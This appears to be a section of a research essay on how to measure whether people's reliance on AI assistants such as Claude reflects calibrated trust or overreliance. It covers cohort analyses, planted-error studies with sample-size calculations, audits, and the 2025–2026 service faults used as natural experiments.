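To decide between calibrated trust and overreliance, researchers would need to know which tasks people check, which errors they catch and what the missed errors cost. The two readings predict different results:

| What researchers could measure | If trust is calibrated | If people overrely |
|---|---|---|
| Checking by task risk | Rises steeply with the chance and cost of an error | Stays almost flat as risk rises |
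| Checking after a visible error | Rises on similar tasks and falls back only after many good results | Hardly changes, or falls back after a good result or two |
| Response to a better model | Checking falls mainly on tasks where errors became rarer | Checking falls everywhere, including where the model is no better |
| Response to a worse model | Checking rises once there are signs of trouble | Checking stays low until something goes badly wrong |
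| Catch rate as experience grows | Steady or rising, for equally difficult errors | Falling |
| Errors that slip through | Mostly ones that weren't worth a check | Many that a worthwhile check would have caught |

The prediction about visible errors is a better test when the task or the model is new to the user. If someone has closely checked 100 similar answers and then finds the first mistake, their best guess at the error rate is still about 1%. That may be well below break-even, so they may have no reason to change anything.

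### Why an overall checking rate is not enough

Suppose people hand over 1,000 tasks. The AI errs in 2% of one half and 12% of the other, which makes 10 errors in the safe half and 60 in the risky half. Checks catch 80% of errors. One group of users mostly checks the risky tasks, and another checks half of everything. With the earlier costs of $8 for a check and $200 for an uncaught error, they compare as follows:

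| | Safe tasks checked | Risky tasks checked | All tasks checked | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective users | 10% | 90% | 50% | 26 | $9,200 |
| Even-handed users | 50% | 50% | 50% | 42 | $12,400 |

Both groups would give the same answer to a survey asking how often they check. The best possible policy, checking every risky task and no safe ones, would cost $8,400. The even-handed users' approach costs $4,000 more because they rely on the AI too much on risky tasks, where skipped checks add $2,800, and too little on safe ones, where unnecessary checks add $1,200.

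The overall checking rate can fall even when users let fewer errors through. If the even-handed users stopped checking safe tasks and checked 80% of the risky ones, their overall rate would fall from 50% to 40%, but they would let through about 32 errors instead of 42.

Researchers therefore need to measure how steeply checking rises with risk. It rises by eight percentage points for each extra point of error probability among the selective users and doesn't rise among the even-handed users. To estimate this slope, researchers need a measure of risk that doesn't depend on what the user did and uses only what the user could have known beforehand. The measure should also include how serious an error would be, because a 2% chance of a wrong drug dose deserves more attention than a 12% chance of a clumsy sentence.

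### Following the same users over time

AI companies have account histories, so they could see whether the same person behaves differently in their sixth month than in their first. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* for about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. To find people who were probably new, they left out anyone who had used the chatbot in the first three months of the year. They then compared each person's early and late conversations with changes in the whole population.

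Individual habits barely changed as people gained experience. Their messages became 6–10% more complex, while the corresponding changes in the population were about three times as large. The rest of the change came from new users, who behaved differently from earlier ones.

New users could explain the whole jump in directive use in August 2025 only if they were more directive than the newcomers of February 2026. The Copilot data makes such a difference between cohorts more plausible. If new users do explain the whole jump, few people need to have changed how much they trusted Claude. But Hicke and Tomlinson did not measure delegation or checking, and they point out that averages can hide people who change in opposite directions.

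The main flaw of this design is that experience and calendar time advance together. Someone who checks less in their sixth month may have become complacent or may have a better model. Companies can partly solve this by comparing users who joined on different dates after the same length of use. For example, users who reach their sixth month in August and in November have equal experience but different models. Companies also have to account for users who quit.

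In the AI Fluency Index, Anthropic says it plans to run "cohort analyses" comparing new and experienced users, use qualitative methods to study behaviour that chat logs don't record, and examine whether encouraging people to iterate makes them evaluate Claude's work more critically. Comparing different people at one time would have the same selection problem as the tenure figures, so the cohort analyses will be much more useful if Anthropic follows the same people over time.

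### Recording checks as people make them

Chat companies have records of source clicks in their products, makers of coding tools have records of test runs, and employers can often see what happens to a document afterwards, including any edits.

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, propose several measures of this kind. One is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the AI's draft into the version the person used. Another is a calibration curve, which plots how often people rely on the AI against how often it is right. They also suggest tracking source clicks and follow-up questions, and argue that heavy reliance with little verification may be a warning sign even if conventional scores look fine.

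Some of the data for code is already public. *AIDev* (2026) describes a collection of agent-written pull requests that several studies of reverts have used, and lists open questions that researchers could answer with this data. One is whether developers make follow-up changes when an agent submits code without tests. If they do this more often for payment systems than for documentation, their checking rises with risk.

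Hospitals could collect similar data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a clinical example in which safety teams monitor clusters of clinician overrides, the time staff take to process the AI's output, and near-miss reports. Near-miss reports are useful because they record errors that somebody caught, which accident statistics leave out.

The main flaw of recorded actions is that they may be poor checks, like the overly general ones some programmers ran in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Edits are also ambiguous, because many have nothing to do with accuracy.

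Logs of how people work with a chatbot might help distinguish calibrated trust from overreliance. In the pilot study *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people three tasks (a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan) and a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, copying, pasting, idle time and switches to other windows. People who let more misinformation through tended to skip reading the task at the start and to copy and paste often. Those who let less through read the task carefully and often edited text after pasting it.

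Some participants who relied heavily on the chatbot hesitated, asked it a follow-up question and then accepted the false answer. A researcher who had only the chat logs could easily mistake that question for healthy scepticism. These patterns are correlations in a small group of young people recruited through two universities. Participants also had time limits that made the chatbot hard to avoid. Liu and colleagues have published the dataset, so other researchers can test whether the same signals predict missed errors elsewhere.

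### Planted errors in everyday work

Planting errors in Claude's answers during people's normal work would directly measure how often they catch mistakes. Nobody has this data yet, so an AI company or an employer would have to run the test. Volunteers could agree to have a deliberate mistake put in a few of Claude's answers over three months. Before they could send or publish the work, the software would point out any planted mistake they had missed.

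The errors should look important but do no harm. A person with well-calibrated trust has little reason to check a party invitation for a wrong weekday, so a test using such errors would make sensible people look careless. A better test would plant a wrong total in an invoice and block the invoice until the person has seen the correction.

The main flaw is that people who know about the test may check more than usual. A long trial with few errors reduces this problem, because people probably stop thinking about the test after a while. Comparing newcomers with long-standing users is also safer than relying on the catch rate itself, because if both groups know about the test, their extra alertness may largely cancel out. Volunteers will still differ from people who decline.

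Such a study can be fairly small. Suppose researchers want to tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%, and show each person one planted error. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). These choices correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard approximation for the number of people per group:

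n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

Rounded up, that is 95 people in each group. Smaller differences take many more:

| Catch rates to tell apart | People per group |
|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | about 95 |
| 55% and 45% | about 390 |
| 52.5% and 47.5% | about 1,570 |

Giving each person several errors reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. With five errors per person and a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same person, about 42 people per group would be enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from one of 40%.

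Testing whether people became less selective takes a larger sample, because researchers would have to compare the gap between risky and safe tasks at two dates. To detect a 20-point change in that gap, they would need about 190 different people in each of four groups, or 760 in total. That is still a tiny fraction of Claude's user base, so cost and consent are more serious obstacles than sample size.

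Nobody can now run this test on the users of August 2025, so it could only establish a baseline for later changes in delegation.

### Model releases

When a model changes, researchers can see whether people check its answers differently. AI companies have the logs needed for this, including records of which model answered each request. The main flaw in this comparison is that people usually choose when to switch models.

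*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 through a free public service and then tried GPT-4 when it became available there. In the wider sample, people formed habits in how they phrased requests within their first three to five conversations. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, the 246 phrased their requests in much the same way each time. After switching, they varied their wording about as much as a typical new user, so a new model seems able to unsettle these habits.

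That mildly supports calibrated trust, since people who treat a new model as unfamiliar may also check it more closely. But Zhu and colleagues measured only how people worded their first message, and the people who chose to try GPT-4 may have been unusually curious.

Anthropic took its November 2025 sample just before it released Claude Opus 4.5, and the next one about three months later, in February. A change between the two could come from adding heavy users rather than from the release, because the samples seem to cover different customers. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* describes November's sample as coming from free and Pro accounts. In the public dataset that began with Handa and colleagues' study, the label for February's sample also includes Max, a more expensive plan.

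### The faults of August and September 2025

Temporary faults can be better experiments than releases, because users don't choose them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that made Claude's answers worse in late summer 2025:

| Fault | When it affected users | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | Worse answers from Sonnet 4, in 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour |
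| Misconfigured servers corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious syntax errors in code |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of words | From late August to 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Lower quality, in ways that were hard to reproduce |

These faults can't explain the peak in directive use. According to Anthropic, the public sample for that month covers 4 to 11 August, when only the routing fault had begun, affecting fewer than 1% of requests to a single model. The next sample came in mid-November, two months after the fixes. Bad answers in between may have made some people more hands-on and so contributed to the fall, but two samples that far apart can't show whether they did.

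Anthropic could learn much more from its internal logs by comparing people whose requests reached the wrong servers with similar people whose requests did not, during the same days. It could also compare how people respond to a visible fault, such as Thai characters in an English email, and to a drop in quality that gave no obvious warning. If trust is calibrated, people should check more after the visible fault, at least for a while. A lack of response to the hidden drop would be weaker evidence of overreliance, because people can't adjust to a fault they can't notice.

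The comparison would have to look at what people did after they were getting normal answers again. People often send another message just because an answer was bad, which would lower the directive share even if they were no more careful than before. An increase in test runs over the following two weeks would be better evidence that they were checking more.

Heavy users were also more likely to encounter the routing fault. If 0.8% of requests had gone wrong independently, someone who sent ten requests would have had about an 8% chance of at least one bad answer, and someone who sent 200 would have had about an 80% chance. Follow-up requests actually tended to go to the same wrong server, so the bad answers were concentrated among fewer people. Anthropic would therefore have to compare people who used Claude equally often and for similar work.

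News of the problem would also complicate the analysis, because users who never got a bad answer may have started checking more after reading about other people's. People had been complaining online for weeks before Anthropic announced on 12 September, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

The faults could support a useful study, though probably a better one of Claude Code than of Claude.ai. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and the tool's logs include test runs. Only Anthropic could run the study. It hasn't said how much the faults raised the error rate, and its usual evaluations didn't detect the drop in quality.

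Another set of problems, in spring 2026, offers a cleaner comparison. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug, present from 26 March to 10 April, that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user came back, Claude kept losing its earlier reasoning and became forgetful and repetitive. People who returned after 55 minutes are probably much like people who returned after 65, but only the second group could have encountered the bug. If the second group checked Claude's work more closely than the first, the bug would be the likely reason. Researchers would need to know which sessions the bug affected, since an unrelated change suppressed it in most command-line sessions.

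During the same period, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude Code does before it answers. Most users kept the lower setting, even after Anthropic made it easier to see and change. This could reflect complacency or a sensible preference for speed on easy tasks. Anthropic had announced the change in the product, so this case is weaker evidence of what people notice by themselves.

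### Surveys linked to logs

Chat logs record the task and how a person delegated it, while surveys can cover what the person did outside the chat. Linking the two would let researchers estimate how checking rises with risk, including checks that leave no digital trace.

Anthropic's survey for its June 2026 report already has most of what is needed to ask people whether they check Claude's work, but the report gives no results on this. A useful question would be about one recent task and sent within a day or so of it: "Before you used this spreadsheet, did you check any of the figures, and how?" People can answer that more accurately than a question about how often they check in general.

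The main flaw in the survey data is that respondents may not be representative of users or answer honestly. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women, and managers made up 23% of respondents but only 4% of sessions. Anthropic could weight the responses to correct for such differences, but it would be harder to correct for people who say they checked something because they think they should have.

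Researchers could ask a second question some weeks later about how things turned out. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend this kind of delayed follow-up for advice and planning, where mistakes take time to emerge. They would define overreliance as relying on the AI and not achieving the outcome one wanted. That definition is simple to apply but counts some bad luck as overreliance, so researchers would still need to compare the risk with the effort of checking.

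### Auditing delegated work later

In an audit, experts check a random sample of finished work for errors that nobody has reported. Employers have their own documents, public code is available on GitHub, and court filings are often public. A random sample avoids the main weakness of incident records, which include only mistakes that somebody has noticed and reported. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on such records when they had language models classify 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that the number involving overreliance had grown as AI spread.

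An audit is most informative if the employer has kept the AI's original output as well as the version people used. Suppose 100 original reports contain 12 errors that matter, and five of those remain in the final versions. People caught the other seven, or 58%, and researchers could measure this without planting errors. Sorting the same reports by risk would show whether people caught more of the errors that mattered most.

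The main flaw in an audit is that auditors miss errors too. Using two independent auditors helps because their overlap can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same. The second auditor found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If the second auditor also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 24 / 0.6, or 40. The two auditors together found 36, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, which is likely with fluent AI text.

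In code, later corrections can serve as an easier audit, but researchers have to know who made them, because an agent's repair of its own code is weak evidence that a person noticed the fault. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of later modifications to agent-written code. The figure fell to 83.7% when they also counted as agent-made any change whose description named a coding agent as co-author. Some developers don't mention an agent's help, so the true share may be lower.

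### What the public data allow, and what privacy rules out

Anthropic's public datasets support one partial test. For each type of task, they give the share of conversations that were directive and, since November 2025, the share that Claude judged successful. If people delegate sensibly, the directive share should be higher on tasks where Claude succeeds more often. It should also have risen most between November and February on tasks where success improved most, though a change in which customers were sampled could affect this comparison. The datasets also include estimates of how long a person would need for each task. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so these estimates could serve as a second measure of risk.

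This would test whether people delegate according to risk, which is only part of calibration, because someone can delegate a risky task and then check it thoroughly. It also can't be applied to the rise itself, because the success measure did not exist in August 2025.

For each task, Anthropic publishes the success rate and the share of conversations of each type, but not the success rate for each type. If half the conversations on a task are directive and 70% of all the conversations succeed, the success rate could be 40% for directive conversations and 100% for the rest, or the reverse. Publishing the success rate for each type would let researchers learn more about delegation without revealing anything about individuals.

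The data contain only totals, so they don't show which conversations came from the same person. Anthropic also excludes countries with fewer than 200 conversations and regions with fewer than 100 from its processed figures. It hides small task categories too, which may include some rare tasks with serious consequences. It now samples conversations every day but publishes monthly totals, which would obscure a fault that lasted nine days.

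Some of these limits are unavoidable. Outside researchers can't expect to read private chats, and no AI company should track what people look up elsewhere without their consent. Privacy controls slowed Anthropic's own investigation of the 2025 faults, because they restricted which conversations engineers could see. But a company can follow individuals internally and publish only averages, as Hicke and Tomlinson did by reporting every figure for groups of more than 200 people.

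The main public alternative is WildChat, a collection of chats from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data, but it is a poor guide to how ordinary people check AI output. Hicke and Tomlinson identified its users by their hashed IP addresses, which can count one person as several or several people as one. They also found that its users resemble the most active Copilot users, and that much of the later data consists of automated requests.

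### Results that would count against each reading

Calibrated trust would be a much less likely explanation if the same people delegated more over time while their checking became less closely tied to risk, or if users checked less after a new release on tasks where the new model was no better. An audit that found many errors a worthwhile check would have caught would add to the evidence against calibrated trust. Researchers would also have to look at who bore the losses, since even well-informed workers in Huang and colleagues' model can delegate too much when part of the loss falls on their employer.

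The overreliance reading would be less plausible if people who delegated more still checked most of their risky work and caught as many equally difficult errors as before. It would also be less plausible if people affected by the 2025 faults had checked more in the following weeks and cut back only after a long run of good answers. A high rate of unchecked work would not be evidence of overreliance if audits found that the harm from missed errors was smaller than the effort the checks would have taken.

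Account histories could also provide evidence against both explanations of the rise. If each person's habits stayed about the same while more directive people joined, neither better judgement nor growing carelessness among existing users caused the rise. Researchers would then have to find out whether the newcomers were checking Claude's work enough, which is a separate question from whether anyone's trust changed.
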